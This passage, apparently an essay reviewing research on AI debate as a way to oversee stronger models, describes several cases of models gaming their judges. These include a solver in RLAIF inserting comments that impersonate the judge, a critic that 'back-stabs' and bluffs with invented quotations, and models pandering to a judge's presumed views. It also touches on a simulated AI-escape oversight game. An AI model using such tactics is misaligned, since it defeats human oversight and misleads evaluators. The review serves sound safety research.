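Supporters of competitive debating say it teaches people to find exactly where an argument fails. Many people notice that something is wrong with an argument but can't say what, so they keep quiet. A precise objection is useful even when it is mistaken, because the other person can answer it precisely. Assigning sides at random also makes debaters look for the best case for views they dislike.

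Critics think competitive debating rewards the wrong habits. Some debaters speak too fast for anyone to follow, or hide the point of an argument until their opponents have no time to reply. Some rely on poor studies because nobody in the room can check them. In certain formats, teams sometimes ignore the motion and argue about debating itself. Admitting a mistake rarely helps a debater win, so debaters learn to say "even if that's true" and move on. Having only 15 minutes to prepare, without research, also limits how much evidence they can use. Debaters disagree about how much this matters, and the Monash Debating Review printed articles for and against "information slides," which give everyone some background facts along with the motion.

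Defenders of the British Parliamentary format answer that the ordinary intelligent voter, whom judges are meant to imagine, shouldn't be impressed by speed or sophistry, and that the worst stories come from other formats. This reply is reasonable as far as the rules go, but judges can themselves be charmed.

Schwardmann and colleagues found that the gap in factual beliefs between proposers and opposers was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and about 4 among more experienced ones. Experienced debaters may have learned to keep the facts separate from the case they are making. But they were just as biased as the others about which side would win, and people who are careful about facts may simply stay in debating longer. To find out whether debating makes people better at catching errors, researchers would have to randomly assign beginners to a season of debating or of some other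 activity, and test both groups before and after.

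## What happens when both debaters become stronger

Unlike tournaments, experiments on questions with known answers can show whether better debaters lead judges to the truth more often. Judge accuracy has usually risen a little on reading questions when both debaters became stronger, but results in mathematics are mixed.

### Short and long debates between people

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reviews the first results, which were discouraging. Barnes and Christiano reported a negative result with human debaters in 2020. Parrish and colleagues published two more in 2022, finding that neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made people significantly more accurate on hard multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. A year later, in Michael and colleagues'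 New York experiment, judges answered 84% of questions from the same set correctly with debate and 74% with consultancy.

We can't tell from these two studies how much the debaters' skill matters, because the studies differed in other ways too. Many of the New York participants belonged to a university debate team, but their debates were also longer and more flexible, and the judge could take part in them. Michael and colleagues thought these changes to the format explained the better result. They also hid the story from the judges, who therefore had more to learn from the debaters. The baselines differed as well. Parrish and colleagues tested whether debate helped people answer the questions at all, while the ten-point gain in New York was measured against consultancy, a weaker baseline.

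The New York experiment offers one closer comparison, because Michael and colleagues also held debates with GPT-4 arguing both sides. Michael's team found no benefit from these debates, as Khan and colleagues point out. GPT-4 presumably argued less well than the students, so this result fits the idea that skill helps, although GPT-4 and the students also differ in other ways.

### Twenty debaters on one reading task

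Khan and colleagues used language models for both sides, which let them change the debaters' strength while keeping the questions, rules and judge the same. They took QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories and kept only those that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. As in New York, each debate set the correct answer against a tempting wrong one, and only the debaters could read the story. The debaters wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, so neither could reply to a point until the next round.

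Software again marked genuine quotations from the story as verified. A debater could still mislead the judge by quoting selectively, but an invented passage would carry a warning. (The judges sometimes believed unverified quotations anyway.)

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection to make a debater stronger without retraining it. The debater writes N versions of an argument, and a second model picks the one it predicts the judge will find most persuasive. The second model can't read the story, so it can't check the facts. Khan and colleagues also tried having a model criticise a draft for the debater to revise, but this helped less than best-of-N.

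Applying these methods to four language models produced 20 debaters of different strengths. The debaters met in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters earned higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and this gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

In a debate between copies, this gap is the truth advantage, *m* in the rating model. If the gap widens as debaters improve, judges should be right more often when both sides are strong. Khan and colleagues tested this on 400 other questions by having each debater argue against its copy, and judge accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. On this task, greater skill on both sides seems to have helped judges find the truth instead of cancelling out.

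With one of the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions of each argument, judges reached these accuracies:

| What the judge had | Language-model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

In the rating model, 76% corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points. The human judges read arguments only from this strong debater, so their results show that debate helped people, but not that people become more accurate as debaters improve. All the evidence for that trend comes from language models acting as judges.

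Some of the rise in accuracy was also almost certain. If two debaters write nonsense, the judge learns nothing and gets about half the questions right, so replacing them with competent debaters can hardly make the verdicts worse. It would be more informative to know whether accuracy keeps rising among debaters that are already good, but there is little data on this. GPT-4-Turbo stopped gaining strength when it had more than 16 versions to choose from, and Arnesen and colleagues call the trend ambiguous for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

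The stronger debaters also used more verified quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often made quotations up or copied them inexactly. In a separate test, the judge was less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurate when they could quote but not argue, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one. Much of what Khan and colleagues measured as strength may therefore be skill at finding the right passage. Their review of the human judges' mistakes supports this. The most common cause was a weak argument from the correct side, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly.

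### Why stronger consultants made judges less accurate

Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend in consultancy. As they made consultants more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones.

Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, and half the consultants are defending a wrong answer. Even if the judge accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy can't be higher than 60%. But in a debate the judge has to reject one side, so making both sides more persuasive doesn't by itself raise or lower accuracy.

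The language model that judged these consultancies was close to that limit, agreeing with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, according to Arnesen and colleagues. Julian Michael, who led the New York study, described it in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, as "way too exploitable by consultancy." The contrast between the two trends is a good reason not to rely on a single persuasive adviser, but it might have been much smaller with a more sceptical judge.

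### Training a debater against itself

Arnesen and colleagues tried to remove this weakness by training the judge first. Without this training, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with their consultants 72% of the time, so they trained it on human judgments from the two earlier studies until its confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

They then trained the debater, a small model called Llama 3 8B. It first learned to imitate transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. In self-play, it wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the debate continued from each of them to the end. The judge's final confidence was the score for each speech, and training made the debater more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring one. The debater received no labels showing which answers were correct.

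The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against an earlier version of itself. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions when the trained debater argued both sides than when the earlier version did. Training a consultant to be more persuasive did not clearly change the judge's accuracy. In 2023, Radhakrishnan at Anthropic reported an earlier attempt to train debaters that produced no significant gain in accuracy.

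The 4-point gain is statistically solid but small for such an improvement in skill. Winning 82.5% of debates corresponds to a lead of about 270 rating points, whereas a rise in judge accuracy from 75% to 79%, for example, adds only about 40 points to the advantage of arguing for the right answer. Only a small part of what the debater learned therefore seems to have favoured the right answer. The rest seems to have been about equally useful for right and wrong answers, so it cancelled out when the debater debated itself.

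### Does the judge need to hear a reply?

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because each side would expose the flaws in the other's argument. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy. Two of these let the judge consider both sides, but neither side saw the other's argument.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
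| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case on its own; the researchers average the two judgments | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without seeing the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, including each side's answer to the other's opening | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but seven of those points appeared when the judge read two one-sided cases together. The other two may come from better cases rather than from the replies, because the debater had learned to argue against an opponent and the consultant hadn't. When Arnesen and colleagues shortened the debates to one turn, which left no opportunity to reply, the judge was just as accurate.

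Other experiments also suggest that replies matter less than expected. In Khan and colleagues' debates, language-model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and extra rounds made weaker judges less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* covers code and logic problems in which one model proposes an answer and another criticises it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position on whether the answer was right, and later rebuttals did not change accuracy. This is weaker evidence about real opponents, because the critic wasn't trying to win regardless of the truth. In a discussion of the post *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers agreed that their form of debate was not adversarial.

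A small model such as Llama 3 8B may be bad at refuting arguments, or the judge may have ignored good replies. But even if the judge gains little from an opponent's replies, a speaker who always faces an opponent in training seems to learn to bring evidence. By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words as at the start. The consultant, which had no opponent, quoted about 70% less, though that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. The debater's new habits worked almost equally well on a different judge, while the consultant's worked much less well.

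If judges mainly benefit from seeing more of the evidence, stronger debaters should help less when the judge can already see all of it. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues gives some support to this. According to Arnesen and colleagues, the study replicated Khan and colleagues' pattern on reading questions but not on other kinds of task.

### Better answers and worse verdicts in mathematics

In the reading experiments by Khan's and Arnesen's teams, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. Two training experiments from 2026 are closer to the original proposal, because one copy of a model chooses its own answer to a mathematics problem and another copy criticises it. Each experiment has two results, the accuracy of the answers and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

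In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B on competition problems, with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposer's goal was to get the judge to accept its solution, and the critic's goal was to get the judge to reject it. In the longer version of the game, the proposer could reply to the critic, but the critic spoke last.

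For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer with the same judge but no critic, and another with the answer key in place of a judge. All the proposers became more accurate on new problems. With the weak judge, the proposers that faced a critic ended up between the other two in accuracy, as the researchers had hoped. When Qwen3-30B itself was the judge, the three methods gave similar results, probably because it could recognise almost every correct solution from the start.

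The weak judge's verdicts in the longer game became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned what Wells and colleagues call a "back-stab" strategy, in which it agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

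The proposer probably kept improving because correct solutions still won somewhat more often than wrong ones. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, for example, the proposer loses most of its debates, but training still favors correct solutions because they win twice as often. That might satisfy someone who wants a better mathematician, but the training made the verdicts less informative, because a win for the critic became much weaker evidence that the solution was wrong.

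Wells and colleagues did only one training run for each method, and they acknowledge that they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. They attribute the critic's behaviour to the rules, under which the critic always gained from a rejection, even when the solution was correct, and always spoke last.

### A critic that kept the judge reliable

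Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) got a better result at Google DeepMind with a similar game, a stronger model and harder problems. Their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studies reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Their baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model judges another's answers without a critic.

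The debater was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed the same throughout. The judge voted on each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its answers had started to get worse. One of its tricks was to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, which about 90% of its solutions did by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations also became careless and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

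With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed stable for much longer. The table shows the solver's best accuracy on new problems.

| Training method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The two-point improvement is small. The researchers put the probability that it is real at 99.87%, which is too high because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic but declined without it. This matters more than the two-point improvement because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

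Kenton and colleagues paired versions of the solver and critic from slightly different points in training to check whether both were improving. The solver improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. While they improved, the judge's ability to recognise correct answers did not clearly change. This looks more like the two sides' gains cancelling out than like the rise in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found.

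Even this result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think that without a restriction like this, debate training will probably teach the critic to exploit the judge. Khan and colleagues had earlier seen the same bias in their judge and also limited argument length.

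They also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. So replies can help, at least when the judge can't work out the answer and one side is bluffing.

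A critic that knows the truth may still have trouble getting the judge to accept it. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its decisions too noisy for the critic to learn from.

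The two mathematics studies differed in so many ways that their different outcomes are hard to explain. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its easier problems before training, so it had less to learn. The critic speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since it also spoke last in the DeepMind team's basic game.

### Whether the critic has to improve too

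In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment tried to strengthen each side separately. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. The researchers could then simulate a stronger proposer or critic by selecting that side's most persuasive entries.

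Adding a critic usually made the selected solution more likely to be correct, and on programming problems it reversed a decline that appeared when the proposer tried only to please the judge. But a critic using its most persuasive objections did no measurably better than one using ordinary objections. Replies improved results on programming and puzzles but hurt them on formal proofs.

In preliminary runs of the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, using a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the two have to train together.

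Both findings could be right. Choosing the best of 20 solutions may not push a proposer hard enough to find a fixed critic's blind spots, whereas many steps of training would. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. Its critic was also at a disadvantage because the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning to save money. The critic often announced a flaw, realised it was mistaken and moved on to another, so the judge may have distrusted it by the time it found a real one. The estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic.

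### How far the results extend

The debaters in these experiments may be poor liars. Khan and colleagues used models already trained on human preferences, which tends to make them honest, and found that the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. If stronger models are also more reluctant to lie, the debater arguing for the truth would gain a larger advantage as both debaters became stronger, even if lies were no harder to defend.

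Best-of-N selection partly addresses this worry, because it makes the same model more persuasive without more honesty training, and judge accuracy still rose. But it can only choose from what the model writes, and a model that tends not to lie may not write one good lie in 16 attempts. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, but it soon learned during training to ignore the instruction because correct answers won more often. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently from one that was told to.

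Verified quotations also made lying harder. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was true, and the judge couldn't tell. In most real disputes, no program can verify the evidence. The Rootclaim judges could look up a paper that Miller cited, but confirming that he had quoted it accurately wouldn't show that the paper was right.

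Strong debaters don't guarantee accurate judges when there is no hidden text to quote. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, argue both sides of factual claims about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, well below the 88% that people reached in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The questions differed, and Carro and colleagues deliberately included many judges who started with a false belief about the topic, so the comparison doesn't show that newer debaters are worse. The experiment also used equally strong debaters throughout, so it didn't test whether weaker ones would have helped the judges less.

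The experiments also cover a narrow range of skill. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, and Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters date from 2023 and early 2024. A trend among these models might level off or reverse among much stronger ones.

The reading questions were also simple in that the judge, who couldn't see the story, often needed only the right passage from it to choose between two answers. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might still discover obfuscated arguments. Their debates had only two turns, and Khan and colleagues kept each turn short, so the debaters had little room to hide an error in a long argument.

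## When one side is stronger or has the easier task

When two copies of a model debate each other, neither can win by being the better debater. Opponents outside the laboratory are seldom so evenly matched. One may argue better, or believe its case while the other defends an assigned position. One may also have a case that takes much longer to refute than to state. Any of these advantages can go to the wrong side, and they need different remedies. Pairing debaters of equal skill, for example, doesn't shorten the time needed to refute a claim.

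### How much skill it takes to beat the truth

In the rating model, a debater with the wrong answer wins half the time when its lead in skill equals the truth advantage. For the strongest debaters on the reading task, the truth advantage was about 200 points. A debater with a 200-point lead in skill would win 91% of debates when it had the right answer and 50% when it had the wrong one, or about 70% overall. If two debaters swap answers halfway through their debates and one wins more than about 70% overall, it can probably beat the other even when it is wrong.

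Khan and colleagues ran a tournament that included 40 pairings. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the stronger debater's average win rate passed 70% in five of them. In four of those five, it must have won most of the debates in which it had the wrong answer, however much having the right answer helped. The best debater averaged 86.5%, so even if it won every debate in which it was right, it must have won at least 73% of the others.

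| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's average win rate | Lowest possible win rate with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, revising its draft after the best of 16 criticisms | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 86.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 4 drafts and 8 criticisms | GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing from 2 drafts | 82.9% | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 32 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing from 8 drafts | 81.9% | 64% |
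| GPT-3.5-Turbo, choosing from 16 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | 77.4% | 55% |

The last row is the most worrying because both debaters are the same model. One could choose from 16 drafts, which is more like extra preparation than extra talent, and that was enough to make the wrong answer win more than half the time.

Mismatches this large were rare, partly because the tournament paired debaters with similar records. For instance, when GPT-4-Turbo debated Claude 2.1 and each chose from 16 drafts, GPT-4-Turbo won only 53.5% of the time. A skill gap that small would hardly affect how often the correct side won.

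A more accurate judge can also respond more strongly to differences in the debaters' skill. When the debaters were equal, GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge than GPT-3.5-Turbo. But when Khan and colleagues gave both judges the same transcripts from the most lopsided pairing, Claude's average win rate was 86.5% with GPT-4-Turbo and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have been better at recognising a good argument, whichever side made it.

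A rating measures how well a debater persuades a particular kind of judge, so these gaps may look different to people. In a smaller experiment, Khan and colleagues had human judges read debates between copies of each of two weaker debaters. The judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, so the evidence that stronger debaters help doesn't come entirely from language-model judges, although the questions differed. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results, even though language-model judges had rated them 139 points apart and the better of them only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo.

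### A gap between the judge and the debaters

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of gap, between the debaters and the judge rather than between the two debaters. It models oversight as a game between a "Guard," which tries to prevent deception, and a "Houdini," which tries to get away with it. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis, so the result reported for debate at a gap of 400 rating points is for debaters who are more capable than the judge.

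At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time. Their three other games, a party game about finding a hidden killer, a search for sabotaged code and a simulated escape by an AI system, had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%. The 51.7% comes from a model of nested oversight, in which a trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. It is the chance that every step succeeds, given the number of steps that makes that chance highest, and not the judge's accuracy in a single debate.

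In their measurements of single debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters neither fooled the judges more often nor helped them more. This was true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the results were similar on the reading questions and a logic task. On a fourth set of questions, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference.

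Engels and colleagues find this promising, because highly persuasive debaters did not overwhelm the judge. The result is still weaker than that of Khan and colleagues, whose judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. The flat result looks more like the case in which both debaters' gains cancel out. Engels and colleagues also warn that some positions may be easier to argue whether or not they are true, and that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

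### Debate champions against AI

The gap between two persuaders can be large even when one of them is a world champion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to increase their agreement, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

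The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
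| Online workers who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |

The AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, more than the 3.6 points by which the elite debaters beat ordinary online workers.

Coaching made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters and let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also open any of their old conversations and see what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

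That lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally it replied almost at once and averaged 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI may have had other strengths, but they apparently helped only when it could write more words.

The experiment was closer to consultancy than to debate, because each conversation had a single persuader and no opponent, and the policies had no factually correct answer. An opponent could have challenged the AI's claims, and if both sides had used the same AI, its advantage would have cancelled out. The results are a reason to worry about debates in which only one side has such a system. Equal word limits would probably remove much of the system's advantage, but a written debate with no length limit would preserve it.

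An earlier study from the same group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. The AI systems had no opponent in that study either. Khan and colleagues' consultants similarly misled the judge more often as they became more persuasive.

### Debaters who believe their own case

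A debater who sincerely believes a false answer can defend it without lying, and may do so very well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied how much belief matters for language models. They asked four models a set of moral dilemmas and contentious questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated each model's consistent answer as its belief, though they admit this is a fairly weak measure. The models then argued both sides of each question before a less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

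All four models had higher ratings when they defended what they had earlier said they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it usually preferred the ones that went against the model's belief, rating them as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. That might explain the quality ratings, but not why the better arguments lost. A simpler explanation is that the judge, Haiku, already shared the debaters' beliefs. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku chose the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it. One question asked whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and Haiku probably had an answer before reading the debate. If Haiku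 shared most of the other models' beliefs, a model defending its own belief would usually have been defending Haiku's too, and could have won with a worse argument.

Carro and colleagues think their results support the idea that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The results are weak support for this, because the questions had no known answers and the experiment didn't separate the debater's belief from the judge's.

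If belief does help a debater, the right side wins more often when the belief is true. Suppose the right side has a 100-point advantage when neither debater has a belief about the answer, and a debater that believes its case gains 60 points against an opponent that doesn't believe its own. When two copies of a model debate, they share the same beliefs. If the model believes the correct answer, the right side has a 160-point advantage and wins 72% of the time. If the model believes the wrong answer, the right side's advantage falls to 40 points, and it wins 56% of the time. If belief were worth 150 points instead of 60, the right side would win 43% of the debates in which the model was mistaken.

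Experiments with known answers could easily miss this. A capable debater with the story in front of it will usually believe the correct answer to a reading question, so the measured truth advantage probably includes some advantage from belief. The measured advantage would then be too high for questions on which the model is confidently wrong. If the debaters could choose their answers, as in the 2018 proposal, both copies might choose the same false answer, and the judge would hear no argument for the correct one. The effect should be smaller in debates between people like Miller and Wilf, who each believed their own side.

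Letting debaters choose their side also doesn't guarantee that they defend what they believe. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to the models as a person whose views conflicted with theirs. The models then often defended the judge's presumed position instead of their own. They rarely switched without a description of the judge.

### The last word

Carro and colleagues also compared simultaneous and sequential debates. In simultaneous debates, both sides wrote each round's argument without seeing the other's. In sequential debates, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument before replying and had the last word.

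Speaking second was a clear advantage in Carro and colleagues' debates. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings, and the models swapped places, so a difference in skill couldn't explain it. The judge probably gave some weight to attacks that the first speaker had no chance to answer. The honest program in the 2018 digit game also did better when it moved second, but the advantage in these debates went to whichever model spoke last, not to the truth.

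Alternating which debater goes first makes a tournament fair on average, but it doesn't correct any single verdict. Having both debaters write at the same time, as Khan and colleagues did, removes the advantage of turn order but delays every reply by a round.

### Arguments that cost more to refute than to make

Even when the debaters are equally skilled, the side defending the correct answer may have the harder job. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that their human judges got wrong. In 26% of them, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations from the story. In 14%, it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. A debater can quote one misleading sentence, and the opponent may need to explain much of the plot to show why it is misleading.

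In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a much harder version of this problem, which they called obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater can't tell which part of an argument is false. In the debate about counting primes, the honest debater could always say which half of the range contained the false count.

Factoring is a standard example. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number has no prime factor ending in 3. He says there is no such factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. If his claim is false, at least one of those statements is false. But his opponent can identify a false one only by locating a factor, and no known method can factor most numbers of that size in a reasonable time, so she has to guess. If she guesses wrong, they spend the rest of the debate dividing up a range that contains no such factor, and she loses.

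The debater who made the argument doesn't know where the error is either. His opponent may have good reason to doubt him, since he can't factor the number himself, but she can't point to a mistake.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and the opponent has time to check 10. If she has no idea where to look, she finds the error 10% of the time, and the wrong side wins the other 90%. If she could tell which half of the argument contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on, she would need only seven decisions to find it.

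An observer therefore learns very little when the opponent finds no error. Suppose half of all such arguments are sound and the other half contain one error. If the opponent checks ten steps and finds no error, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 53%. The opponent would have to check 81 steps without finding an error to raise it to 84%.

An honest debater could say that her opponent's argument must contain an error somewhere, and she might be right. But a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge would have no way to tell the two complaints apart.

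Making both debaters stronger could make this worse if their ability to write arguments grows faster than their ability to check them. For example, if improved debaters can write an argument of 1,000 steps but check only 50, the opponent finds the error 5% of the time instead of 10%, even though she can check five times as many steps as before.

### What two newer protocols guarantee

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have proposed two sets of rules that make it less of a problem when a refutation takes a lot of work. Under the rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debaters argue about the result of a fixed procedure instead of making whatever arguments they like.

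Suppose a judge could decide whether a drug works by reading 5,000 clinical trials and recording a judgment on each. One debater writes out the whole procedure with every judgment filled in. The other carries out the same procedure and points to an entry that is wrong. The judge then reads that one trial.

In the 2018 theory, an honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computation to play well. Under the new rules, it needs only a manageable amount, which depends on the length of the procedure, and it can still beat a dishonest debater with vastly more computing power. The judge's work also stays small, which is why the method is called "doubly efficient."

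The guarantee covers only questions that such a procedure can answer, and the honest debater must be able to carry out every step, including predicting the judge's judgments. In the 100-step example, an honest opponent who can make all 100 checks will find the error, but one who can make only 10 may miss it. When the judgments are uncertain, the result must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probability of each judgment don't change the final answer much.

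*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals more directly with errors that the opponent can't locate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

The estimator no longer has to find the false step. In the 100-step example, it could give each step a 99% chance of being correct. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is only 37%, so the prover has not established its conclusion. To do so, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, which is hard if it can't locate the error.

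Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under these rules with roughly as much computation as its opponent uses. This guarantee is weaker than the one in doubly-efficient debate, because it is of little use to an honest debater whose opponent has far more computing power. However, it doesn't require the honest debater to carry out a complete procedure.

It also requires stability. The estimator could give the same 99% to every step of a perfectly sound argument, and the honest prover would then have to show that a step deserved 100%, which may be very difficult. The guarantee therefore applies only when small mistakes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. This rules out a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct, but not a conclusion that needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to be correct, since lowering each probability from 99% to 98% hardly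 affects that conclusion.

It isn't obvious how many important questions have stable arguments. Both results also describe what debaters can achieve if they play well and the judge decides the small questions correctly. They don't show that training will produce debaters who play that way.

### Many small claims in a live debate

A speaker can create a similar imbalance in a live debate even when every error is easy to find. Suppose the speaker makes a new claim every ten seconds for ten minutes, and each takes a minute to refute. An opponent with the same amount of time can answer only 10 of the 60. Sceptics call this tactic a Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a creationist known for debating this way.

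The opponent may know what is wrong with all 60 claims and lack only the time to explain it. More time would solve the problem, and so would a rule that each speaker must choose a few claims to rely on. Neither would help much against an obfuscated argument, because the opponent still wouldn't know where the error was.

How the claims fit together also matters. If the speaker's conclusion depends on all 60 claims, the opponent can win by refuting one, which is how the 2018 proposal is supposed to work. But if each claim is a separate reason to believe the conclusion, refuting 10 leaves 50 unanswered. A judge who accepts any plausible unanswered claim, as university judges generally should, will then credit the speaker with most of them.

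A well-prepared opponent can work out many rebuttals before the debate, as Miller had done for the supposed early cases of COVID-19. The same claims would probably have worked much better against someone hearing about cases like Connor Reed's for the first time.

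## What the judge can check and what the judge already believes

A good rebuttal helps the truth only if the judge can tell that it is better than the claim it answers. When Miller said that investigators had rejected all 92 suspicious hospital records, the Rootclaim judges could look up what the investigators wrote. A judge who couldn't do that would have had only two conflicting claims, and Miller's skill would have helped him just as much if he had been wrong.

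How debaters' skill affects the verdict therefore depends on which evidence the judge can see, whether the judge can assess it, and what the judge believed before the debate.

### Access to the evidence

In the reading experiments, the judge couldn't read the story, but a skilled debater could show the judge a verified quotation from it instead of asking the judge to trust a description. Debate helps less when the judge can also read the text, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

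In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had models of different strengths debate on several kinds of task. Who was debating mattered more when the judge couldn't see the source text than when the judge had everything the debaters had. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, but less consistently than Khan and colleagues had found.

### The ability to assess it

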